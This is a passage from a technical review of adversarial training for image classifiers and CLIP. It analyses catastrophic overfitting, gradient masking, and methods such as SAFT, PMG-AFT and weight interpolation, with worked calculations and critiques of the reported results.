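With random starts, the gap between FGSM and PGD-10 grew from 8 points to 77. A researcher who tested only with FGSM would have concluded that the final model was more than twice as robust as the best one. In the last row, the model kept 11.4% accuracy under PGD-10 but almost none under AutoAttack, so ten PGD steps can also be too few.

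### What happens during the collapse

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. PGD-10 accuracy on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. More frequent measurements showed that most of the fall happened within 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

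Pan found a short warning before robustness fell. He measured the cosine similarity between the FGSM perturbation and a PGD perturbation, which is close to 1 when both attacks change the image in the same direction. The similarity dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the fall, then reached zero. No statistic he recorded once per epoch gave a consistent warning.

Pan also saved a running average of the weights, in which each update counts for 0.05%. The average kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. He then interpolated linearly between the averaged weights and the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, but the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the averaged ones. On this evidence, the training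 loss neither encouraged the collapse nor prevented it.

That is an argument against the common view that the network learns to exploit a weak attack, but Zhao and colleagues have evidence for this view. They compare the collapse to a backdoor, a shortcut that an attacker plants in a model by adding a small pattern to its training images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can contain information about the label, which a network can learn to use to recognise the class. When they added a training term that acts on the part of the perturbation shared by all images of a class, the random-start method no longer collapsed, and its final PGD-10 accuracy was 34.0% instead of zero. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between collapsed and backdoored models because it comes from an intervention.

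*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* similarly finds that some perturbations from the one-step attack lower the loss instead of raising it, and that a few of these appear before the collapse. In its experiments, a penalty that suppresses these perturbations eliminated the collapse. Pan describes the attack as having no effect on a collapsed model, but these results suggest that it sometimes helps the model. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that a collapsed network has lost nearly all the features that several classes share, though this loss could as easily be a consequence of the collapse as a cause.

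### Gradient masking

A collapsed model shows gradient masking. Harmful perturbations exist within the budget, but the gradient no longer leads an attack to them. In Pan's runs, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% after the collapse, while PGD-10 broke the model. The three-step attack moved each pixel by 2/255 per step, so it could change a pixel by at most 6/255, short of the 8/255 budget. This limit alone does not explain why the attack succeeded less often as the model became weaker.

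A network can mask its gradients by bending the loss surface or by becoming very confident, which makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Croce and Hein found the second problem in PGD tests. For two classes, the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin. This factor is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about two billionths at a margin of 20. A network can reach such margins by scaling up all its logits by the same factor, which changes none of its predictions.

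CLIP's usual training settings seem to avoid the worst of this. TeCoA uses at least two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255, within which the loss stays closer to linear. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* reports that a version trained with two steps on TinyImageNet kept 31.3% accuracy on that dataset under 100-step PGD (PGD-100) and 27.2% under AutoAttack, so its accuracy did not collapse under the stronger attack.

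A frozen copy of the pre-trained model would probably not prevent catastrophic overfitting. A penalty on the target model for departing from the frozen model's predictions on clean images would hardly reflect the damage, because clean accuracy rises during the collapse. Comparing predictions on attacked images has a similar weakness, because the target model classifies those images well once the training attack has become harmless. None of these experiments used a frozen pre-trained model, so this is an inference.

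Pan tested a repair that resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on validation images falls too far below its best value. He applied it to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did with them, and mean AutoAttack accuracy over four runs with resets was 50.5%. The running average is a recent and robust reference from the same model, whereas the original CLIP has almost no robustness.

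Two of Pan's negative results matter for auxiliary branches. A moderately strong constant pull towards the average weights, used in place of occasional resets, ruined training because it also undid useful learning. Resets failed with plain FGSM training, where the weights drift steadily in one direction and the average eventually drifts too. Pan's theory of why resets work assumes no such drift, but his detailed measurements of the collapse come from plain FGSM training, so they describe the collapse well but are weaker support for the theory.

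### Other distances and larger budgets

Narrow robustness can occur even if the training attack always finds the worst perturbation within its budget. A per-pixel budget allows small changes to every pixel, while an L2 budget allows a large change to a few pixels. The images permitted by the first budget form a box and those permitted by the second form a ball, so each set can contain images that the other leaves out.

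Suppose two linear classifiers each classify images with 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1 correctly by a margin of 0.3. The spread-out classifier gives every pixel a weight of 0.01. The concentrated classifier gives one pixel a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. An attack with an L∞ budget ε can lower the margin by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An attack with an L2 budget r can lower it by up to r times the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

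| Classifier | Largest fall in margin, L∞ budget 1/255 | Largest fall in margin, L2 budget 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out | 0.39 (error) | 0.35 (error) |
| Concentrated | 0.004 (correct) | 0.35 (error) |

Training against the per-pixel attack would favour the concentrated classifier, which resists that attack almost completely. But that classifier is no better than the spread-out one under the L2 attack, which can change the one important pixel by 89 of 255 levels.

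The same mismatch appears in real, nonlinear networks. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which robustness dropped sharply when training and testing used different distance measures, and notes that improving L∞ robustness typically reduces L2 robustness. To address this, Wang, Mo and colleagues train one copy of the network for each kind of attack and periodically average the copies' weights.

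Robustness also depends on the size of the perturbation. Training at 1/255 trains a model to answer correctly only within that budget, and the first error may lie just outside it. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* reports that TeCoA's mean accuracy on 15 held-out datasets was 26.0% at 1/255 but 2.3% at 4/255. This drop is not a sign of false robustness, because the larger budget permits perturbations that were not part of training.

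### Fine-tuning on geometric masks

Visible changes to an image may be even less like the training attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested how far robustness to one such change carries over to its variants. They overlaid images with a semi-transparent grid of coloured polygons and could vary the number of sides, grid density, number of nested outlines, colours and opacity. Because the mask does not depend on the model's gradients, their procedure has no inner maximisation and is closer to data augmentation than to PGD training. This makes it a fairly clean test of narrow robustness.

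The researchers fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks for three epochs, with masks on half of the training images at an opacity of 64 out of 255. The first network's masks were all triangles in one colour scheme, the second's were the same triangles in two colour schemes, and the third's were randomly chosen shapes and grids in both schemes. The researchers then measured the attack success rate, which is how often a mask made a network misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly. A lower rate is better.

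Robustness carried over well to new shapes. The attack's success rate against the original ResNet-50 was 38.7% with five-sided polygons and 46.8% with 20-sided polygons, but it stayed below 16% against all three fine-tuned networks. Rotating the mask by 45 degrees also made little difference, though the rotated mask was also the weakest against the original network.

The network trained only on triangles was also fairly accurate at higher opacity. In a separate test on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the researchers used a denser grid of hexagons. At an opacity of 128, twice the training value, this network was 87.2% accurate, compared with 26.2% for the original network. Six human participants averaged 93.3% on small samples of the same kind.

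New colours caused the main failure. The network trained on one colour scheme was more vulnerable to both of the others, and all three networks did worse on a scheme that none of them had seen. Zimmerli and colleagues report that varied training helped, as the network trained on random masks beat the others by 18% on two masks that differed from the training masks in colour, shape and grid at once. They conclude that networks learn to ignore shape and colour separately. The experiment covers one architecture and only three colour schemes, so it can't show how general that separation is.

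Matching a frozen copy of the original network during fine-tuning could help preserve the accuracy and resistance it already had, but it could not add resistance to attacks that fool the original, which matters most. Fine-tuning lowered clean ImageNet accuracy from 80.0% to between 75% and 77%, and matching the frozen copy on clean images might have prevented some of that loss. It might also have preserved any tolerance of ordinary colour changes, since random shifts in saturation fooled the original network on only 2.3% of images. But triangle masks at an opacity of 128 fooled it on 92.2%, so its predictions on masked images would be poor targets. The same limit applies to L2 attacks and larger budgets on CLIP. New resistance has to come from the attacks used in training or from a reference that is itself robust.

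### Attacks computed against text

An attack on CLIP depends on the text as well as the image, so a perturbation computed against the prompt "This is a photo of a dog" may work better against that wording than against the concept of a dog. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* proposes a method called SAFT to address this problem, and begins with a test on six animal classes in ImageNet. The researchers perturbed images to lower their similarity to the plain prompt, then measured similarity in two other ways. One used descriptions written by a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill". The other compared such descriptions with separate patches of the image.

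| Measure of similarity to the correct class | Attacked images with lower similarity than the original (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 100 |
| Written descriptions | 64.8 |
| Written descriptions and image patches | 28.6 |

These figures don't show how often CLIP made a mistake. CLIP picks the class most similar to the image, so an attack can raise the similarity to "dog" and still succeed by raising the similarity to "wolf" even more. The lowest figure reflects both richer text and a change in how CLIP processes the image.

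SAFT puts the descriptions into the training attack. A language model answers the question of what each class looks like, and CLIP's text encoder ranks the answers by their similarity to the class name. SAFT keeps the five highest, partly to remove invented details. PGD then looks for the perturbation that most reduces the average similarity to these K = 5 descriptions:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t_y^{(k)})\big)$$

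where φ and ψ are CLIP's encoders, as in TeCoA's loss, and t_y^(k) is the k-th description of the correct class y. The outer loop trains the image encoder to raise this average again. In practice, the researchers built SAFT on the loss of TGA-ZSR, an earlier method that also supervises which parts of an image the model attends to, so TGA-ZSR is the natural baseline.

After fine-tuning on TinyImageNet with two-step PGD at 1/255, SAFT averaged 35.4% robust accuracy on 15 held-out datasets under PGD-100, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 55.3% for SAFT and 54.6% for TGA-ZSR. Ranking and filtering the descriptions accounted for 1.7 points of SAFT's robust accuracy.

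Other results in the paper make the gain less certain. SAFT's lead over TGA-ZSR shrank from 3.9 points under PGD-100 to 1.2 under AutoAttack. SAFT was also more accurate under a CW attack (37.5%) than under PGD-100, whereas the other three methods compared were less accurate under CW. Part of SAFT's advantage may therefore be false robustness. The number of descriptions also has a large and irregular effect. The table gives mean robust accuracy under PGD-100 on TinyImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of object photographs.

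| Descriptions per class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 50.3 | 50.8 | 43.9 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 48.6 | 45.2 | 48.1 | 46.5 | 45.1 |

TGA-ZSR's mean on these four datasets, calculated from the published figures, is 47.1%, and half of the ten settings fall below it. If SAFT were robust because it covers more meanings, accuracy should rise with the number of descriptions and then level off. The researchers chose five descriptions after seeing results on datasets they also used for the final comparison, which favours SAFT.

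There is also little sign that the baseline, TGA-ZSR, had overfitted to the wording of its training prompt. The researchers tried 12 prompts that were not used in training, including "a sketch of a" and "a tattoo of the" followed by the class name. TGA-ZSR's mean robust accuracy on three held-out datasets was 46.8% with the training prompt and fell by at most 3.2 points with the others. SAFT was more robust under every prompt but no less sensitive to the wording, since it started from 53.2% and also lost at most 3.2 points. A more direct test would compute the attack against rich descriptions and run it on a model trained with plain prompts, but the paper doesn't report one.

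After one epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet, SAFT had a robust accuracy of 30.8% on the held-out datasets, slightly below the 31.3% of TeCoA with its plain prompts. SAFT's clean accuracy was much higher, at 63.1% against 53.6%, but most of that difference comes from its TGA-ZSR loss, since TGA-ZSR alone reached 62.4%.

A frozen reference can help more with overfitting to the attack's text than with a weak search or an untested kind of change to the image. FARE computes its attack without text, by pushing the embedding of the attacked image as far as possible from the frozen CLIP's embedding of the clean one. The resulting perturbation can't be specific to a prompt, but it may use part of its budget on embedding differences that don't affect classification with any list of classes.

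## A frozen copy of the model as the auxiliary branch

The simplest auxiliary branch is an unchanged copy of the pre-trained model. Wang and colleagues use such a copy in PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning). The method keeps TeCoA's attack and classification loss and adds a penalty for differences between the target model's predictions and the original CLIP's. It uses the frozen copy only during training, so the finished model runs as fast as one fine-tuned with TeCoA.

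### One training step

As in TeCoA, the embeddings of the class prompts stay fixed, and both models use them. Each batch of images goes through four stages:

1. PGD perturbs each image to raise the target model's cross-entropy loss. The frozen model plays no part in the attack.
2. The target model computes class probabilities for the attacked image (P_adv) and for the clean image (P_clean). The frozen model computes them for the same attacked image (P_ori-adv).
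3. Three loss terms compare these probabilities with the label y and with each other.
4. The gradient of the total loss updates the target model's image encoder.

For one image, the loss is

$$L=\underbrace{-\ln P_{\text{adv}}(y)}_{L_{\text{robust}}}+\alpha\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{ori-adv}})}_{L_{\text{general}}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\text{clean}})}_{L_{\text{clean}}}$$

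L_robust is TeCoA's loss, and L_general is the auxiliary branch's loss. L_clean compares the target model's outputs for the attacked and clean images, without using the frozen model. It resembles the penalty in TRADES. Wang and colleagues set both α and β to 1 in their main experiments.

Suppose that there are three classes and that class 2 is correct. The probabilities are:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 (correct) | Class 3 |
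|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, attacked image (P_adv) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Frozen model, attacked image (P_ori-adv) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Target model, clean image (P_clean) | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The three terms are then

$$L_{\text{robust}}=-\ln 0.7=0.357$$

$$L_{\text{general}}=0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.6}+0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.3}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1}=0.373$$

$$L_{\text{clean}}=0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1}+0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.85}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.05}=0.072$$

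and the total is 0.802. The auxiliary branch contributes the largest term, although the target model has classified the attacked image correctly. Its penalty arises because the frozen model has not.

### When the attack fools the frozen model

The gradient shows what this penalty does to the target model. If P is the softmax of the logits z, the gradient of the KL divergence from P to a fixed distribution Q is

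$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}{\partial z_k}=P_k\left[\ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k}-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\right]$$

Training moves against the gradient. The table gives the resulting push on each logit of the attacked image, with P_clean treated as fixed. A positive number means the update raises the logit.

| Term | Class 1 | Class 2 (correct) | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_robust | −0.20 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
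| L_general | +0.29 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| L_clean | −0.12 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Total | −0.03 | +0.15 | −0.12 |

The auxiliary branch lowers the correct class's score slightly more than the label raises it, so without L_clean this update would reduce the target model's confidence in the right answer. Adding L_clean makes the score rise, but only half as fast as under TeCoA's loss alone.

The first update follows only L_robust and L_clean. The two models are still identical at that point, so every ratio P_k/Q_k is 1, and both the divergence and its gradient are zero. The pull toward the frozen model grows as the models separate. If the frozen model gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the target moves to (0.58, 0.32, 0.1), the divergence is about 0.001. Moving twice as far, to (0.56, 0.34, 0.1), roughly quadruples it to 0.004. The term therefore resists large changes in the predictions strongly and small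 ones hardly at all.

Early in training, the frozen model misclassifies nearly all the attacked images, because PGD computes them against a target model that is still almost identical to it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the original CLIP classified only 0.4% of attacked TinyImageNet images correctly. As the target model changes, the frozen model may misclassify fewer of the images. Wang and colleagues don't report how many it misclassifies later in training, though the usefulness of the branch depends on this.

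### The direction of the KL term

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and PMG-AFT puts the target model's distribution first, so the term weights each class by the probability that the target model gives it. The penalty is therefore much larger when the target model gives high probability to a class that has almost none under the frozen model than when it gives low probability to a class that is likely under the frozen model. Knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, often puts the reference model's distribution first.

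The choice matters most when the frozen model is confidently wrong. The next table shows the probability of the correct class that minimizes the sum of L_robust and L_general for a single image, with α = 1 and without L_clean.

| Frozen model's probabilities (class 2 is correct) | Order used in PMG-AFT (%) | Reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 94.2 | 92.5 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 66.1 | 65.0 |
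| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 27.6 | 50.5 |

In the reverse order, the minimum lies halfway between the label and the frozen model's output, so the correct class keeps at least half of the probability. PMG-AFT's order doesn't guarantee this, and in the last row its loss is lowest when the model gives the correct class 27.6% and a wrong class about 72%. Confident errors are probably common, since PGD searches for them and CLIP's low temperature turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. A network can't choose its output separately for each image, so these values only indicate the direction in which the loss pushes the output.

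One remedy is to use a frozen model that the attack does not fool. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, found that perturbations computed against one CLIP architecture often have little effect on another. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32, as Wang and colleagues had, and kept the same KL term on attacked images, but their frozen reference was ViT-B/16, which divides each image into smaller patches. Compared with their own run of PMG-AFT, mean robust accuracy rose from 30.0% to 38.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.3%. When they added a warm-up stage, in which the reference predictions came from clean images, robust accuracy was 35.2% and clean accuracy was 57.8%. Their training schedule also differs from PMG-AFT's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the reference.

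A reference made robust on the fine-tuning dataset worked badly. When Fu and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on TinyImageNet and then used it as the reference, the target model's robust accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 31.3% to 51.9%, but it fell on all nine other datasets in the comparison. The target model had learned the reference's overfitting along with its robustness.

### The original results

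Wang and colleagues tested PMG-AFT in the same experiments as TeCoA. After fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, PMG-AFT had a mean robust accuracy of 31.95% across the 16 datasets, compared with 26.96% for TeCoA. Its mean clean accuracy was 55.71%, compared with 46.99% for TeCoA. The table also includes the supplement's results for CIFAR-100 and again separates the fine-tuning dataset from the other 15.

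| Fine-tuning dataset | Model | Robust, same dataset (%) | Robust, 15 others (%) | Clean, same dataset (%) | Clean, 15 others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | TeCoA | 19.3 | 27.5 | 48.8 | 46.9 |
| TinyImageNet | PMG-AFT | 14.8 | 33.1 | 46.9 | 56.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | TeCoA | 39.3 | 20.2 | 69.5 | 55.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | PMG-AFT | 36.3 | 25.4 | 60.2 | 56.5 |

In both experiments, PMG-AFT was less robust than TeCoA on the dataset used for fine-tuning and more robust on the other datasets. After fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, the dataset gap defined earlier was about 10 points for TeCoA and roughly zero for PMG-AFT. Nearly half of this difference came from PMG-AFT's lower robustness on TinyImageNet (14.84% against 19.33%). Wang and colleagues take the lower figure as evidence of less overfitting. A fooled reference would also lower it, because the auxiliary branch then works against the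 labels on the training images. The loss of prior ability was 13 points for TeCoA and 4 for PMG-AFT.

Robust accuracy can rise because a model classifies more clean images correctly or because a larger share of its correct answers survives the attack. After fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, the ratio of mean robust to mean clean accuracy was 57% for both TeCoA and PMG-AFT. The five-point gain in robust accuracy was therefore proportional to the gain in clean accuracy, and there is no sign that PMG-AFT's correct answers were harder to overturn. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the ratio rose from 38% to 46% while mean clean accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, so the model did become harder to attack. All of that clean gain came from the tissue scans in PCAM.

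The gain in robustness was also uneven. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 account for nearly half of the improvement on held-out datasets after training on TinyImageNet, and the mean gain on the other 13 was about 3.5 points. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 40.8% to 67.0%. Wang and colleagues' attack was probably too weak on this dataset, where the undefended CLIP had also scored surprisingly well.

Most figures for single datasets are reported to two decimals but are less precise than that. Many are multiples of 1/256 or 1/512. For example, TeCoA's 19.33% on TinyImageNet is 99 out of 512, and PMG-AFT's 14.84% is 76 out of 512. The tests therefore probably used only a few hundred images from many of the datasets. With samples that small, each of these two figures has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The error in a mean over 16 datasets is much smaller, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain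 a five-point lead. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

When training and testing used the same larger budget, PMG-AFT kept its lead in robust accuracy (22.2% against 17.5% at 2/255, and 17.8% against 12.9% at 4/255). Its lead in clean accuracy fell from 8.7 points at 1/255 to 6.0 at 2/255 and 2.4 at 4/255. The size of the advantage varies across later re-tests. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), for example, reports that PMG-AFT leads TeCoA by about two points in both robust and clean accuracy.

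The extra loss terms lengthen training. An epoch on TinyImageNet took 849 seconds with PMG-AFT, 298 more than with TeCoA (551 seconds). The frozen model probably accounts for the smaller part of this increase, because it needs only a forward pass, whereas L_clean adds a forward and a backward pass of the target model on clean images. Over an epoch, those two passes take about as much work as clean fine-tuning, which took 234 seconds per epoch.

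The paper gives the number of PGD steps used in training as two in its description of the setup and ten in its results. These times make two more likely, because TeCoA took only 2.4 times as long as clean fine-tuning. Two steps would triple the number of passes, while ten would multiply it by about eleven.

### How much of the gain comes from the frozen model

The supplement reports results for several values of α (the weight of the auxiliary branch) and β (the weight of L_clean). All the models in the table were trained on TinyImageNet, and the means cover all 16 datasets.

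| α | β | Mean robust (%) | Mean clean (%) | Robust as share of clean (%) | Robust, TinyImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TeCoA) | 0 | 27.0 | 47.0 | 57 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 28.4 | 58.3 | 49 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 30.9 | 56.7 | 54 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 32.0 | 55.7 | 57 | 14.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 32.5 | 54.2 | 60 | 17.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 31.3 | 53.4 | 59 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 29.5 | 57.2 | 51 | 6.3 |

(For α = 1 and β = 2, the supplement prints a mean robust accuracy of 31.52%, but its figures for the 16 datasets average 32.52%. The table uses the second value.)

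Adding only the frozen branch to TeCoA raised mean clean accuracy by 11.29 points and mean robust accuracy by 1.48. It restored nearly all the clean accuracy that TeCoA had lost, but a smaller share of the correct answers stayed correct under attack. On TinyImageNet, robust accuracy fell from 19.3% to 6.6%, while clean accuracy rose to 61.1%, above the original CLIP's 56.0%. Doubling α in the full method also cut robust accuracy on TinyImageNet by more than half, and halving α raised it. This pattern supports the explanation that adversarial images fool the frozen model, whose outputs then conflict with the labels.

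Adding L_clean then raised mean robust accuracy by another 3.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. About 70% of the five-point gain over TeCoA therefore appeared only when L_clean was present. Wang and colleagues present this increase as evidence of their branch's potential, but L_clean does not use the frozen model.

They report no run with L_clean alone (α = 0 and β = 1), which would be the natural control. If TeCoA with L_clean reached a robust accuracy of 31%, the frozen branch would add almost nothing to robustness and its benefit would be clean accuracy. If it reached only 27%, the robustness gain would depend on combining the two terms. The closest published run, with α = 0.5, lost 0.7 points of robust accuracy and 2.3 points of clean accuracy compared with the full method. This suggests that clean accuracy depends more on the frozen branch than robust accuracy does, but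 that run only halved the branch's weight and did not remove it.

By Wang and colleagues' own figures for each dataset, β = 2 was slightly more robust than the setting they preferred. They compared the settings on the same 16 datasets they used for the main results, so they chose α and β with some access to the test data, although every setting beat TeCoA on both means.

Another missing control is the learning rate. Wang and colleagues describe one learning rate for fine-tuning, 0.00005. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on clean ImageNet pictures and found that two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart. But accuracy on altered versions of the task, outside the fine-tuning dataset, differed by as much as 8 points. TeCoA with a lower learning rate might recover some clean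 accuracy without a frozen model.

### Output probabilities or internal features

L_general compares the two models' output probabilities, although the abstract of the PMG-AFT paper describes the method as reducing the distance between their features. Wang and colleagues also tried matching the features themselves, at the layer before the output, and using other measures of distance.

| What the branch compares | Distance | Mean robust (%) | Mean clean (%) | Robust, TinyImageNet (%) | Clean, TinyImageNet (%) |
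|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | KL | 32.0 | 55.7 | 14.8 | 46.9 |
| Output probabilities | L2 | 27.2 | 48.2 | 19.5 | 49.0 |
| Features | L2 | 22.9 | 38.3 | 28.1 | 56.1 |
| Features | Cosine | 24.5 | 53.0 | 10.2 | 42.4 |

KL divergence on the output probabilities did best on both means, and both kinds of feature matching were less robust than TeCoA. This is weaker evidence against feature matching than it appears, because the same loss weight can make one distance strong and another negligible, and Wang and colleagues don't report tuning the weight separately for each. For example, L2 distance on the outputs gave almost the same results as TeCoA, as if the branch were hardly active. One likely reason is that TinyImageNet has 200 classes, most of which receive very small probabilities. If the target model gives a class a probability of 0.01 and the frozen model gives it 0.001,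 the class adds 0.023 to the KL divergence but only 0.00008 to the squared L2 distance.

The L2 distance on features also gave an odd result, though in a different way. This model was far more robust than TeCoA on TinyImageNet (28.1% against 19.3%) and much less accurate on clean images from other datasets, even though a penalty that keeps features close to those of the original CLIP should limit specialisation. A badly scaled penalty or another problem with the training run could explain this better than a general weakness of matching features. The cosine version behaved more as expected, with higher clean accuracy than TeCoA and lower robustness on TinyImageNet.

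### The mutual-information argument

The supplement also gives a theoretical reason for using the KL divergence on the outputs, with the claim that minimising L_robust and L_general together maximises the mutual information between the target model and the frozen one. Mutual information measures how much one random variable reveals about another. If the claim were right, the branch would provably transfer information from the original CLIP, as well as keeping the two sets of probabilities close.

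The derivation begins correctly. For two distributions P and Q, the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of P:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\underbrace{-\sum_k P_k\ln Q_k}_{\text{cross-entropy}}-H(P),\qquad H(P)=-\sum_k P_k\ln P_k$$

The next step replaces the cross-entropy with H(P) + H(Q) − I, where I is the mutual information. But that expression is the formula for joint entropy, which measures the uncertainty about two random variables together. Textbooks often write cross-entropy and joint entropy both as H(·,·), which may explain the error.

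Two classes are enough to show that the step fails. Let the target model give P = (0.9, 0.1) and the frozen model Q = (0.1, 0.9). The cross-entropy is −0.9 ln 0.1 − 0.1 ln 0.9, or 2.08. Two variables with two possible values each can't have a joint entropy above 2 ln 2, or 1.39, so the cross-entropy cannot be their joint entropy. The entropies of P and Q are both 0.33, and the supplement's formula would therefore give

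$$I=0.33+0.33-2.08=-1.43$$

Mutual information is never negative.

The claim also misdescribes the loss, which rewards agreement between the two models rather than mutual information. More exactly, the cross-entropy part of L_general favours classes to which the frozen model gives high probability, and the entropy part favours less confident predictions. If the target model answered "cat" whenever the frozen model answered "dog", and vice versa, each model's answer would reveal the other's. Their mutual information would then be as high as it can be, yet L_general would penalise the target model heavily.

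Fu and colleagues derive a bound for their related loss that has a similar weakness. Their proof assumes that the KL divergence obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the divergence from one distribution to another is never greater than the sum of the divergences from the first to a third and from the third to the second. This fails for the distributions (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75) and (0.1, 0.9), where the divergence from the first to the last is 0.51, but the divergences from the first to the middle and from the middle to the last add up to only 0.24. Neither error affects the experimental results, but they leave the choice of KL supported only by experiments, including the comparison of distances above.

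### Weight interpolation

A frozen copy can also constrain the weights directly. The cheapest way is to fine-tune without any constraint and then average the result with the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}}=(1-a)\,\theta_0+a\,\theta_1$$

Here θ₀ are the original weights, θ₁ are the fine-tuned weights, and a is between 0 and 1. Wortsman and colleagues tested this on CLIP without adversarial attacks. They fine-tuned a large version on ImageNet and measured its accuracy there and on five related datasets, including sketches, artworks, and photographs that ordinary networks often misclassify.

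| Model | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five related datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the two (a = 0.5) | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beat the other two on both measures. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned model started from the original one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Averaging two networks' weights usually gives a useless model if they were trained from different random starting points. The method adds no computation to training, and users can try different values of a without retraining.

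Adversarial fine-tuning is a harder case because one of the two models, the original CLIP, has almost no robustness. In Wang and colleagues' tests, choosing at random between the original CLIP and TeCoA for each image would give 22.2% robust accuracy and 53.5% clean accuracy. Interpolation may do better than that, as it did for Wortsman and colleagues, but to match PMG-AFT it would have to be about five points more robust than either model. Wang and colleagues found interpolation worse than PMG-AFT, but their plot shows only one point for each method. Interpolation can produce a range of trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy, so the plot doesn't show the best it can do.

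Interpolation can produce useful compromises between clean and robust accuracy when a network has learned from clean and attacked images together. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) interpolates only the classification token, which has one version for clean images and one for attacked images. The best compromises gave more weight to the version for attacked images.

Fu and colleagues interpolate weights at the start of each epoch in their main training stage, instead of once at the end of training. They average the current weights equally with weights saved from the gentler warm-up stage. The saved weights already have some robustness, which the original CLIP lacks, so averaging with them should reduce the model's robustness less.

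### Weight penalties

Another option is to add the distance from the original weights to the training loss. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, call this penalty L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

$$\Omega(\theta)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$$

Ordinary weight decay has the same form but pulls the weights towards zero, away from what the model learned in pre-training. In tests that moved image networks from large datasets to smaller ones, every penalty based on the starting point did better than weight decay. Li and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on the new task rather than preserve old abilities, and they did not use adversarial attacks. Wortsman and colleagues found that no strength of the L2-SP penalty matched the best results of interpolation for preserving accuracy on related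 datasets.

A plain weight penalty is weak because the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how much their predictions differ. Suppose a small part of a network multiplies two weights, 2 and 3, to produce an output of 6. Changing them to 3 and 2 leaves the output at 6, but the squared distance is 2. Changing them to 2.2 and 3.2 raises the output to 7.04, but the squared distance is only 0.08. L2-SP would penalise the harmless change 25 times as much as the harmful one, whereas L_general would penalise only the harmful one.

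Li and colleagues also tested a version that reduces this problem. It multiplies the squared change in each weight by an estimate of its Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. The connection with PMG-AFT is close. For small changes, the KL divergence between the predictions of two models is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}F\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

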